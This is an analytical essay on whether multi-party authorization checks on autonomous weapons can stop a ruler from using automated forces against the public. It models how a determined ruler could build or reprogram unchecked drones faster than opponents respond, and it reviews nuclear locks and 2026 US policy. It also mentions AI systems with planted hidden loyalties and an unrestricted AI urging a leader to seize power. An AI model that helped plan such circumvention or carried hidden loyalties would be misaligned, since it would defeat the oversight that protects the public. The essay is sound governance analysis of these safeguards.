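# The argument that whoever builds the next autonomous weapon can leave out the authorization check

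## What is the authorization check, and what does the argument against it say?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An authorization check built into such a weapon requires named people or bodies to approve before it can use force. Several writers on AI and government have proposed these checks to keep a ruler from turning an automated army on the public. "Ruler" here means the person or small group, elected or not, that commands the state's executive and might use force to keep or extend power. The objection is that whoever builds the next weapon can leave the check out. If the objection is right, the check protects people only until the ruler has a second set of weapons built without it.

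### Soldiers who could refuse

The proposals start from the fact that a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs people to do the firing, and more people to drive them there and pass the order down. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. The human veto is the power of soldiers, officials or engineers to stop the use of force by refusing to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. It attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation probably matters as much as the loyalty, since an officer who thinks the rest of the army won't join a coup has little reason to attempt one.

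The human veto is far from reliable, since soldiers have often fired when told to. But it sometimes works, as when South Korean commanders refused orders in the 2024 crisis, and a ruler can't know in advance when soldiers will refuse.

Autonomous weapons remove the soldier who might refuse an order. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has told the United Nations that AI "would not hesitate or challenge a commanding officer's deployment or instruction". This is too strong as a claim about every possible machine, because a designer could train one to refuse unlawful orders. But a conscript already has a conscience, while someone has to decide to train a machine to refuse.

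According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the call. Each of them could refuse, and would lose that veto if a drone did the whole job alone. CSIS reports that nobody has yet fielded such a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but it sees software as the only way to run these weapons in the numbers that armies now want. The United States is setting up a new command devoted to autonomous warfare, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on the deadlines for it.

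The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the standard one. The journal article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces variations of it in the usage of the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. A ship's missile defence is little use for domestic tasks such as arresting a parliament. The weapons that matter for the human veto are those that can replace soldiers at home, for example by holding a street or hunting particular people.

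### Several people must say yes

If machines replace soldiers, one answer is to build a substitute for the soldiers' veto into the machines. Davidson and colleagues call for command structures in which no single individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup, and they sketch two designs. The first keeps the ordinary hierarchy, with lower-level officers each commanding a small group of weapons, so a general who wants a thousand drones has to go through the officers who command them. The second lets a large group of weapons act as a single force but requires several people to approve its orders first. Bigger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

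Both ideas also appear in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. The list includes multi-party authorization, a limit on the autonomous force that any one human can command, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. In *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short introduction for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours calls for "multiple independent authorisation requirements for extreme actions". That piece draws largely on Davidson and colleagues, so it is evidence that the idea has spread, not that anyone reached it independently.

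The proposals are brief, so the details in this example are invented. Suppose a country keeps 2,000 armed drones in depots around its capital. Each drone stores the digital keys of five people: the defence minister, the chief of the general staff, the speaker of parliament, a senior judge and the head of an independent inspectorate. To send the drones out, an officer drafts an order that gives a place, a period and a kind of target, and the five decide whether to sign. The drone verifies the signatures and can arm only if at least three are valid. It is still an autonomous weapon, because the approval covers the whole mission and the drone then finds and attacks targets without anyone having to approve each shot.

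How much protection this gives depends on who the five are. Any three can approve an order, so blocking one takes three refusals. If the ruler appoints the minister and the chief of staff and can sack them both, the ruler already has two signatures and needs one more, so an order is blocked only if the speaker, the judge and the inspector all refuse. More generally, if an order needs *k* approvals out of *n* and the ruler controls *m* of the signatories, with *m* smaller than *k*, the ruler has to win over *k* − *m* of the others, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the order. If the example required four approvals out of five, two refusals would be enough to block an order, but an enemy could also ground the drones by killing two signatories at the start of a war.

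Another kind of rule caps the force one person can command. If no officer may command more than 50 of the 2,000 drones, the ruler needs 40 officers to send them all. If one officer refuses, the ruler loses only 50 drones, whereas three refusals under the approval rule stop everything. But 40 officers are harder to bribe quietly than one judge. The cap counts as an authorization check if each drone itself accepts orders only from its own officer, but not if the cap is just a line in a manual.

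Davidson and colleagues also want military AI to refuse illegal orders by itself. This would need no signatures, whereas an authorization check leaves the judgment with people. They see problems with relying on AI refusal, because people may not trust a machine to decide what is lawful in a constitutional crisis, and a leader with good AI advisers could search for a legal argument that gets the AI to comply.

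The authorization check also conflicts with the usual idea of military command, in which the chain of command ends in one person. The US memorandum of June 2026 on military AI gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The check is about permission to use a weapon, which is separate from the permission to have one that senior officials give under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), when they approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

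### The argument

Grant the designers everything they could want. The cryptography is sound, nobody can forge a signature, and a drone that somebody opens up wipes its own memory. The signatories are brave and honest. The objection still goes through, or seems to:

1. An authorization check is a property of an object. It binds the weapons that carry it and no others.
2. A weapon can work without the check. Flying, finding a target and exploding do not depend on it.
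3. The ruler controls the making of objects. The ruler commands the ministries that order weapons and the money that pays for them.
4. So the ruler can order new weapons that lack the check.
5. Once the new weapons are numerous or strong enough to replace or overpower the old ones, the ruler can use force without anybody's approval.
6. Therefore the check protects the public only until the ruler has those new weapons.

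In this report, the *checked arsenal* is the existing weapons that carry the check. An *unchecked force* is weapons that the ruler alone can order into use. A *rebuild* is making an unchecked force to replace or overpower the checked arsenal.

The authorization check is like a speed limiter in a lorry. Even if the limiter is impossible to tamper with, it slows only that lorry, and a haulier who dislikes it can look for a lorry without one. The law on selling lorries and the police who enforce it stop most hauliers from doing this, but the ruler is like a haulier who also commands the police.

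The argument is troubling because the human veto has little or none of the same weakness. When an army replaces its rifles, the soldiers who might refuse to fire are still there, so the veto carries over to the new weapons without anyone arranging it. Rulers have tried to get around this with palace guards and foreign mercenaries, but they are also people, who can be bribed, hold grudges, or have relatives in the crowd. An authorization check is present in a new weapon only if someone deliberately builds it in.

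Making the check stricter doesn't help either. Whoever builds the next drone can leave out a requirement for five signatures out of five as easily as one for three out of five, and can just as easily leave out training that makes the drone refuse unlawful orders. A stricter check may even give the ruler more reason to build new drones without it, since a ruler who can usually get three signatures has less need for them.

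The argument concludes only that the check is temporary. The check would hold until the ruler had rebuilt, and the argument doesn't establish whether that would take a month or twenty years. It also assumes a ruler who wants an unchecked force badly enough to go and get one. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many would-be autocrats are opportunists, who would act if they found themselves holding the means but would not set out to acquire them. A check on the weapons already in the depots might be enough against a ruler like that. The argument is about determined rulers, and it is fair to test the check against them, because a safeguard against tyranny that works only on half-hearted rulers leaves out the ones people fear most.

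### Leaving the check out and stripping it out

A ruler could defeat the check in the example in two ways. In *removal*, technicians go into the depots and alter the 2,000 drones, perhaps by loading new software or replacing the five stored keys with the ruler's own. In *omission*, which is what the argument is about, the ruler leaves those drones in place and has a factory build 3,000 others whose software doesn't require a signature.

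Removing the check from an existing weapon and leaving it out of a new one require different defences. To prevent removal, engineers can put the check in hardware that destroys itself when somebody interferes with it, and inspectors can visit the depots and compare the software with a sealed copy. These measures protect only existing weapons. They don't stop anyone from building a new weapon without the check, so the argument would be unaffected even if they prevented every removal.

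Omitting the check from a new model can also look more innocent than stripping the keys out of a working drone. A ministry can say that it left out the signature module to save weight, or because approvals took too long in the last exercise, and this may even be true. Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption, and Davidson and colleagues expect that war or the threat of it could push armies into hasty deployment with poor safeguards. An unchecked force might therefore replace a checked arsenal without anyone having planned a coup, and a later ruler would inherit it.

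Software makes the distinction between removing an authorization check and omitting it slightly less clear. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the programs that assign targets and direct whole fleets, as well as the drones that carry the explosive. Such a program could contain the check. If the ruler's engineers write a new program without the check, loading it onto old drones counts as removal because it alters existing weapons, while writing it for newly built drones counts as omission.

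The argument has no single author, and the six steps above are a reconstruction from the literature. Arms control has long faced a similar argument. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observe that agreements to limit weapons always raise the concern that a party that breaks the terms may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps them, which is why many such agreements include measures to verify compliance. The injured party there is normally another state with its own army and spies, whereas a public facing its own ruler has neither.

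The researcher Carl Shulman came closer in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. He said that restricting automated armies would be like banning nuclear weapons, in that the arrangement must include a way to stop any attempt to break it. On his view, it is not enough for AI systems to refuse an order to overthrow democracy if they do not defend themselves against illegal reprogramming. Reprogramming removes the check from an existing weapon, and a drone that resists reprogramming cannot stop a factory elsewhere from building drones without the check. Shulman's general principle does cover leaving the check out of new weapons, as does his demand that changes to the rules for such systems require broad support, such as a supermajority. But a supermajority rule will bind the next factory only if somebody can enforce it there.

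Davidson and colleagues come closest to stating this argument. They admit that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their say. That exchange is about removing safeguards, but elsewhere they describe a "rapid, secret build-out", in which someone uses advanced AI to design and manufacture a new military force instead of capturing the existing one. They suggest that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard. This amounts to leaving out the check, although they do not present it as an objection to approval requirements. They do seem to have seen that approval requirements would not prevent it. Their table of rules lists distributed control over military AI as the remedy for a flawed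 command structure, and it lists a different rule for the secret build-out, that nobody should develop powerful AI-enabled weapons without substantial oversight from other parts of government.

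## Which steps of the argument are matters of logic, and which depend on facts?

That a weapon can work without the check is about as safe as a claim about engineering gets. Whether a particular ruler could make enough such weapons, escape being stopped and then win with them depends on that country's factories, courts and army. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises about the ruler:

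1. The ruler can order a new weapon that lacks the check.
2. The ruler can find the means and the people to build it in quantity.
3. Nobody stops the ruler before the unchecked force is ready.
4. The unchecked force, once ready, can prevail over the checked arsenal.

### From "can be left out" to "worthless"

Premise 1 needs little defending. Encrypting the drone's maps and targeting software so that it can't navigate until three signatories have signed would make the check harder to leave out, but somebody else could make new maps and software. The only factual question is whether the ruler can order a new weapon, and a ruler who commands the ministries usually can.

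So the next weapon can be built without the check. The claim that the check is worthless is much stronger and needs all four premises. If nobody will sell the ruler engines, the new drone can't be built. If parliament cuts off the money halfway through, the ruler has only half a force. The original conclusion, that the check protects the public only until the ruler has the new weapons, is consistent with the ruler never getting them. The check could therefore still be worth having, just as a lock is worth buying even though it protects a house only until a burglar gets a key.

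All four premises must hold, so doubts about them compound. If the first is certain and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. That is still worrying, but it is far from certain. Opponents need to make only one premise reliably false.

Premise 4 depends on the approval rule as well as on relative strength, because the checked arsenal also needs approval to fight back. In the invented country with 2,000 drones, three of five signatories must approve an order, and the ruler controls two of them, the defence minister and the chief of staff. The speaker, the judge and the inspector can together send the drones to defend parliament, but if the ruler arrests any one of them, the drones stay in their depots. If the rule were four out of five, the ruler's two signatories could ground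 the arsenal by not signing. A stricter check would therefore make it easier for an unchecked force to win. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson makes the related point that if 10 per cent of military AI systems are loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent are enough for a coup.

### The race between building and stopping

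Whether anybody stops the ruler in time depends on three durations. The build time, *B*, runs from the decision to rebuild until the unchecked force is large enough to use. The discovery time, *D*, runs from the same decision until people able to oppose the rebuild learn of it. The response time, *R*, runs from discovery until those people stop the rebuild or remove the ruler. The check protects the public if *D* + *R* is shorter than *B*.

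If the existing drones had no authorization check, the ruler could send them out this afternoon. Against a ruler who is set on getting round it, the check's benefit is a delay of *B* months, the time it takes to build new drones without one.

Suppose *B* is 24 months, *D* is 9 and *R* is 12. Opponents learn of the rebuild in month 9 and stop it in month 21, 3 months before it would be finished. If *B* is 8 months instead, with *D* and *R* unchanged, the force is ready a month before opponents learn of it. If *B* is 15 months, opponents learn of the rebuild 6 months before the ruler finishes it, but they need 12 months to stop it.

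Earlier discovery isn't always enough. If building takes 8 months (*B*) and the response takes 12 (*R*), the opponents will still be four months late even if the project leaks on its first day. Whenever the response takes longer than the building, better inspectors and braver journalists can't solve the problem unless someone also makes the response faster or the building slower.

The three times are also linked. Davidson and colleagues describe building a significant military force today as slow and visible because it takes many people a long time. A ruler who uses fewer helpers therefore changes both *B* and *D*.

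A toy model shows which way this cuts. Suppose the job takes *W* person-months of human work, *N* helpers share it perfectly, and each helper has the same small chance *q* each month of telling someone who can act. The build time is then *W*/*N*. Opponents need to hear by month *B* − *R* at the latest, and as long as *B* is longer than *R*, the chance that they do is about

1 − e^(−*qN*(*B* − *R*)).

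With *q* at 1 in 5,000 and *R* at 12 months, four ways of running the programme come out like this:

| Helpers | Person-months of human work | Build time (months) | Last month in which a leak is useful | Chance of a leak by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12,000 | 24 | 12 | 70% |
| 250 | 12,000 | 48 | 36 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 24 | 12 | 11% |

Halving the team from 500 to 250 hurts the ruler. Each month of work is less likely to be noticed, but the project takes twice as many months, so the opponents' twelve-month response time takes up a smaller share of it. Doubling the team to 1,000 lets the ruler win, because the work is finished before anyone could respond. So, at least in this model, a ruler who depends on human labour does better with a large team that finishes quickly than with a small one that is harder to detect.

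In the last row, machines do nine-tenths of the work, so 50 people finish in the time that 500 needed before, and the risk of a timely leak falls from 70 per cent to 11 per cent. Davidson and colleagues fear this change from advanced AI, which could make a build-up both faster and more secret.

The model is crude. It ignores that a ruler would recruit the most loyal helpers first, which gives small teams a larger advantage than the table shows, and that large purchases can expose a programme even if nobody talks. It also holds *R* fixed, which is probably about right, because faster factories don't make courts or legislatures faster. Davidson and colleagues note that antitrust suits and new laws, two ordinary ways to restrain a company that has grown too powerful, can take years.

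### Whether the ruler tries at all

A ruler who expects to lose the race may never start. Let *G* be what the ruler gains if the rebuild succeeds, *L* what the ruler loses if it fails, and *p* the chance that somebody stops it. Doing nothing counts as zero. Trying is worth, on average,

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

and this is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). A ruler who weighs things up this way refrains above that threshold.

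If the loss from failure is three times the gain from success (*L* = 3*G*), the threshold is *G*/4*G*, or one in four. If opponents act on every timely leak, the 500-person programme, with a 70 per cent chance of such a leak, is then a bad bet for the ruler, and the automated one, at 11 per cent, is a good one. This ruler would also refrain at a *p* of 30 per cent, so a check can deter a rebuild that would succeed seven times out of ten.

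But the threshold depends on the ruler's circumstances. Davidson told AXRP that a company boss who plants hidden loyalties in an AI system has to worry about someone finding them years later, whereas a president can do everything openly, claim a legitimate reason for each step and run less risk. If such a president fails, the only consequence may be that a legislature cancels an embarrassing budget line. If *L* is a quarter of *G*, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance of being stopped no longer deters the president.

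Staying within the rules may not be worth zero either, because some rulers expect prison, or worse, when they leave office. If such a ruler loses *C* by staying within the rules, the threshold becomes (*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *L* at 3*G* and *C* at 2*G*, it is 75 per cent instead of 25. Once *C* is as large as *L*, trying and failing is no worse for the ruler than staying within the rules, so no risk of failure is a deterrent.

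This also depends on what the ruler believes *p* to be. A ruler surrounded by flatterers may underestimate *p* and so not be deterred by a check that should be enough.

### Opportunists and determined rulers

The literature's best-developed reply to the argument is about motive. Davidson and colleagues argue that if many would-be autocrats are opportunists, safeguards that keep them from drifting into a position to seize power might prevent most coup attempts, even if someone determined could remove those safeguards.

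Their example is a leader who has no thought of a coup until an AI system without safety restrictions points out that seizing power would best serve the leader's aims, and supplies a plan with plausible deniability. Without that system, the leader might never have considered it. An authorization check could work similarly. A president with 2,000 obedient drones and a hostile parliament may be tempted to seize power during one bad week. If the drones need three signatures, the same president has to start a programme to build drones without the check and stay committed to it for months or years, risking exposure throughout. Many people who would give in to a brief temptation would never start such a programme.

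That seems right as psychology, but how much it matters depends on how many would-be autocrats are opportunists. Davidson and colleagues don't count them and say they make no claims about how common such power-seekers are, so their "majority" is a guess, though a reasonable one.

The reply is much weaker against a determined ruler, who can start the rebuild long before the crisis in which the weapons will be useful and choose a respectable cover for it. Davidson described one possible cover to AXRP, in which automated factories set up as part of a military research project produce weapons that never join the official forces. Davidson thought this would need something close to superintelligent AI and was unsure it would work.

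In ordinary procurement, a ministry can announce new drones on the day it orders them, while hardly anyone outside the ministry knows that they lack the check. *D* therefore has to be measured up to the point when opponents learn that the check is missing. Even then, they may not agree that it matters. Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of a healthy democracy that its own head of state dismantled, and observes that in such cases it is hard to say when the old order ended. Opponents who can't agree that they are looking at a power grab don't act against it. They could therefore lose even if the discovery time is close to zero, because the response time is so long.

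Opportunism isn't a fixed trait, either. A ruler who asks for three signatures in a crisis and gets only two has learned that the signature requirement can block an order, and may come out of the crisis determined to have weapons that don't require signatures.

### Machines that refuse, and people who can rewrite them

A determined ruler whose drones won't obey can rewrite their software, which is quicker than rebuilding them. That is why Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that machines which refuse bad orders must also resist reprogramming. The refusal depends on the software, so anyone who can change the software can remove it.

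The same reasoning applies to replacement, since new machines need not refuse, however firmly the old ones would have. But the time involved differs. New software might take days to load, whereas new drones need a factory, and the public has a chance to react while the ruler is building.

Shulman's remedy applies less well to drones. For drones to defend themselves against replacement as well as tampering, their designers would have to make them watch the country's arms factories and attack any that made weapons without the authorization check. Few people who worry about automated armies would want one that polices industry on its own judgement. People have to do this job instead, perhaps through rules on weapons manufacturing.

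Several of the measures Shulman proposes for people would shorten the times in the race. Audits of whether military AI still follows its rules would lead to earlier discovery. Shulman also wants very rapid supervision by judges to deal with violations, and suggests that countries might hold elections more often if technology starts to change ten or a hundred times faster. Both would cut the response time, though Wiblin pointed out that the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to change its election schedule. With elections every four years, an eight-month rebuild that begins at a random time has a one-in-six chance of overlapping with an election, but a ruler could avoid any overlap by starting the day after one.

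## Have approval requirements survived from one generation of weapons to the next?

If the argument is right, an approval requirement will disappear once somebody who dislikes it orders the next weapon. Nuclear weapons offer the closest test. Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many of its own with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right number. It has kept using the locks through several generations of bombs and missiles, but some weapons never got them.

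### A lock inside the bomb

Much of the locks' design is still secret, but a history on a Columbia University website outlines it from declassified papers and expert accounts. A 1961 memo proposed putting a small decoder deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a socket near the surface. A switch in the decoder would interrupt the bomb's arming circuits until the right coded signal came through the socket. Anyone without the code would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together.

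The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks. Later mechanical models took four digits, and two people could each hold half the number. The coded switches that followed took four digits at first and eventually twelve. The more advanced ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and the weapon then had to go back to the factory for reassembly.

The lock is hard for a thief, a rogue officer or an ally to remove, but the government that runs the factory can take the old weapon apart and build the new one without a lock. The split code most resembles the approval rules that people now propose for drones, but the two people who held its halves were subordinates in the same chain of command.

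### Why Kennedy wanted the locks

American inspectors who toured NATO bases around 1960 found German and Turkish aircraft ready to take off, carrying American nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the Columbia history, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

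A congressional committee took up the problem, and President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon and about "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The following March the National Security Council gave the work top priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

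The words "to be dispersed" extended the requirement to weapons not yet delivered. Designers of an authorization check would also want a standing order that requires the check in the next weapon. Kennedy could give his order because he commanded the people who would carry it out.

The armed forces resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier, and the engineers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links partly to soothe them. The services eventually accepted the locks because they could then scatter the weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control of them.

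Even with a president's support, the programme took about 14 years. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no lock, and that some local commanders wanted them. The Pentagon took two more years to finish fitting the locks. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks instead of the newer coded switches.

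### The weapons that went without

The largest omission was on the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The Navy didn't want the locks because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and a crew that never received the code could not fire. The Navy could also point out that its missiles were not in foreign custody and were unlikely to be captured. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have locks, but crews activated them only when they brought the weapons ashore.

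The submarines relied on their crews instead of a lock. A launch required several keys, announcements over the ship's loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew, so dozens of sailors would know what was happening and some could refuse. This made the missing lock easier to accept, but a drone without an authorization check has no crew to provide that safeguard. The Navy announced plans for a coded control on its missile submarines in 1997 and later added one, after more than three decades without it.

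Britain did not fit American-style code locks to its own nuclear weapons. The air force armed its bombs with a simple cylinder key until the last of them left service in 1998, and the crew of a British missile submarine can still launch without a code from London. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the government scientist Solly Zuckerman had pressed for American-style locks in 1966. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. There was also a strategic reason not to fit the locks, since a surprise attack that killed everyone who held the codes would have left the submarines unable to launch.

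A lock can also be present and do very little. The Columbia history repeats a well-known claim that the unlock code at American missile silos was once set to eight zeros. The usual explanation is that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied the story. There is better evidence that the B-1 bomber, when it carried nuclear weapons, lacked the link that would have let the crew operate the bombs' locks from the cockpit. Its designers left the link out, apparently to save money. A B-1 on alert would therefore have taken off with its bombs unlocked, though a separate coded switch kept the crew from using them without authorization.

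In each of these cases, the people who would operate or pay for the weapon wanted a weaker lock for reasons unrelated to seizing power. They cited radio contact, speed, cost or the honour of the service. A ministry could give any of these reasons for leaving the authorization check out of a new drone.

### Whose lock is it?

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are evidence against the claim that approval requirements always disappear when the weapons that carry them are replaced. American engineers repeatedly redesigned the locks, usually making them stricter, although the armed services had opposed them at first. But the locks survived because presidents wanted them. They protect a ruler against subordinates and allies, whereas the authorization check would protect everybody else against the ruler.

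A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon never had to defeat the lock, because the code comes through the president's own chain of command. The executive has also decided who holds the codes, so the lock enforces whatever arrangement the president has chosen. Presidents have delegated in advance some authority to use nuclear weapons, and the military has distributed the codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons.

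Other rulers have shared this fear of their own armed forces. During the generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle, the French government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device in Algeria so that the rebels couldn't seize it. The United States has offered details of its locks to other nuclear powers, and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. The Soviets weren't interested and relied on people watching other people, though a former Soviet general later implied that they also had some technical controls. A government seems very unlikely to offer its rivals a device that would require their leaders to get a judge's permission.

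The nuclear record therefore suggests a slightly different outcome from the one the argument predicts. A ruler has good reason to put a lock on the next drone, since thieves, hackers or mutinous officers could turn an unlocked one against him, but no reason to renew the list of people whose consent the lock requires. In the invented country whose 2,000 drones need three signatures out of five, the replacement drones might have better cryptography but accept only the ruler's signature. The ministry could truthfully advertise them as more secure. An opponent would notice the change only by knowing whose keys were stored inside.

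More hopefully, the armed services had to accept locks on nuclear weapons, although they disliked them, because somebody with authority over the services kept insisting. A legislature or court would have to insist in the same way on a check on the ruler, and it would need real control over what the ruler buys. Congress helped start the nuclear lock programme, but it was pushing a president who had his own reasons to agree.

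### A rule about human judgment

A written rule that covers all autonomous weapons also covers the next model, whereas a lock has to be fitted to each new one.

The main American rule of this kind is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its stated aim is to reduce the chance that autonomous weapons malfunction and attack unintended targets. It requires the department to design the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets rules for testing and training, and it established the senior officials' reviews of new autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment, clarified the reviews and added the department's ethical principles for AI.

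The directive does not require several people to approve an attack. Its reviews involve several officials, but they decide whether the department may develop or field the weapon, and all of them answer to the president. Once a weapon is in service, one commander's judgment can be enough. Liang notes in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. If the invented country had only a rule like this one, its ruler alone could send out all 2,000 drones, provided somebody had thought about where they were going and what they would attack. Other laws might forbid the order, but this rule would not give a second person the power to stop it.

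A ministry can also argue about which weapons the rule covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition affects which weapons need the senior review, because the directive exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, meant to make AI respect the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* set a 90-day deadline and called for a review every year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum keeps accountability for military AI within the chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. After the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the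 memorandum also directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit what the government may do with their technology. An AI system that respects the chain of command would presumably obey the person at the top, which is the opposite of what an authorization check is for. The deadline passed in early September, and in December it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had published a new text.

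### What the Senate panel approved

Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law. It added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy, and approved the draft 18 to 9. These rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while keeping continuous human oversight. They also include parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

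The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment involves. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if something failed. The department would have to keep records of how the weapon chose its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee would also write the existing review process into law and give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

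Two of the proposed bans are more relevant to a ruler who might use weapons against his own people. Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) that the draft would stop the military from using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, or to launch nuclear weapons. The first ban could make it illegal to hunt domestic opponents with drones, which the directive's phrase about human judgment does not do. But the ban would work only if somebody enforced it against the president, because the draft would not require weapons to be built so that they need the consent of a judge or legislator to operate.

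Record-keeping might also help. If the department had to store the logic by which each weapon chose its targets, and inspectors could read those records, they might notice sooner that a new model lacked a requirement the old one had. But if only the ruler's own officials could read the records, nobody else would be alerted.

The bill then ran into a dispute over the war with Iran. Although Kelly had added the provision, he voted against the bill in committee because of its cost and the president's conduct of the war. Senate Democrats blocked it in mid-July. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July, with a plan to attach a contentious voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). That version contains a separate order to update policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star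 Command for Autonomous Systems*).

By the middle of October the full Senate had still not passed a version, so Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's bill with the committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong rules on military AI. At the end of November the Pentagon was still preparing in case Congress did not pass the legislation it wanted for its new drone command, so the panel's rules had apparently not become law by then.

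### One command for the drones

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for that new body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. Its mission includes working with industry to build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or navy to buy and organise its own equipment.

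The Senate draft would permit a single command for drones. The command's stated purpose is to fight foreign enemies, and there are ordinary military reasons for grouping drones together. But one headquarters could then influence both how the military uses autonomous weapons and what it orders next. If a future law required an authorization check, a command that found the check inconvenient might also be writing the specification for the next drone. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense that the command's powers to buy equipment would be limited (*SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026).

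A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. But the officials setting it up wrote in their November memo that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had already used a memo in July to create a single manager for unmanned systems. A secretary can concentrate existing legal powers among fewer officials this way without waiting for a vote, but can't create new ones.

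### Which rules could one official cancel?

| Rule | Condition for using force | Who could cancel it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's order on nuclear locks | A code from the president's chain of command | The president, though locks already in weapons would remain |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment | The defence secretary |
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | None of its own; it orders a new directive | The president |
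| The Senate panel's provisions, if enacted | Human judgment, with means to supervise and intervene | Nobody; Congress would have to change the law |
| Powers delegated to the drone command | None | The defence secretary |

Forethought says the department could rescind the directive "at any point". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told Small Wars Journal for *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) that the executive can also reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress. A statute would be harder to undo, but Tsotniashvili warned that it might preserve only the appearance of human control without ways to hold people accountable.

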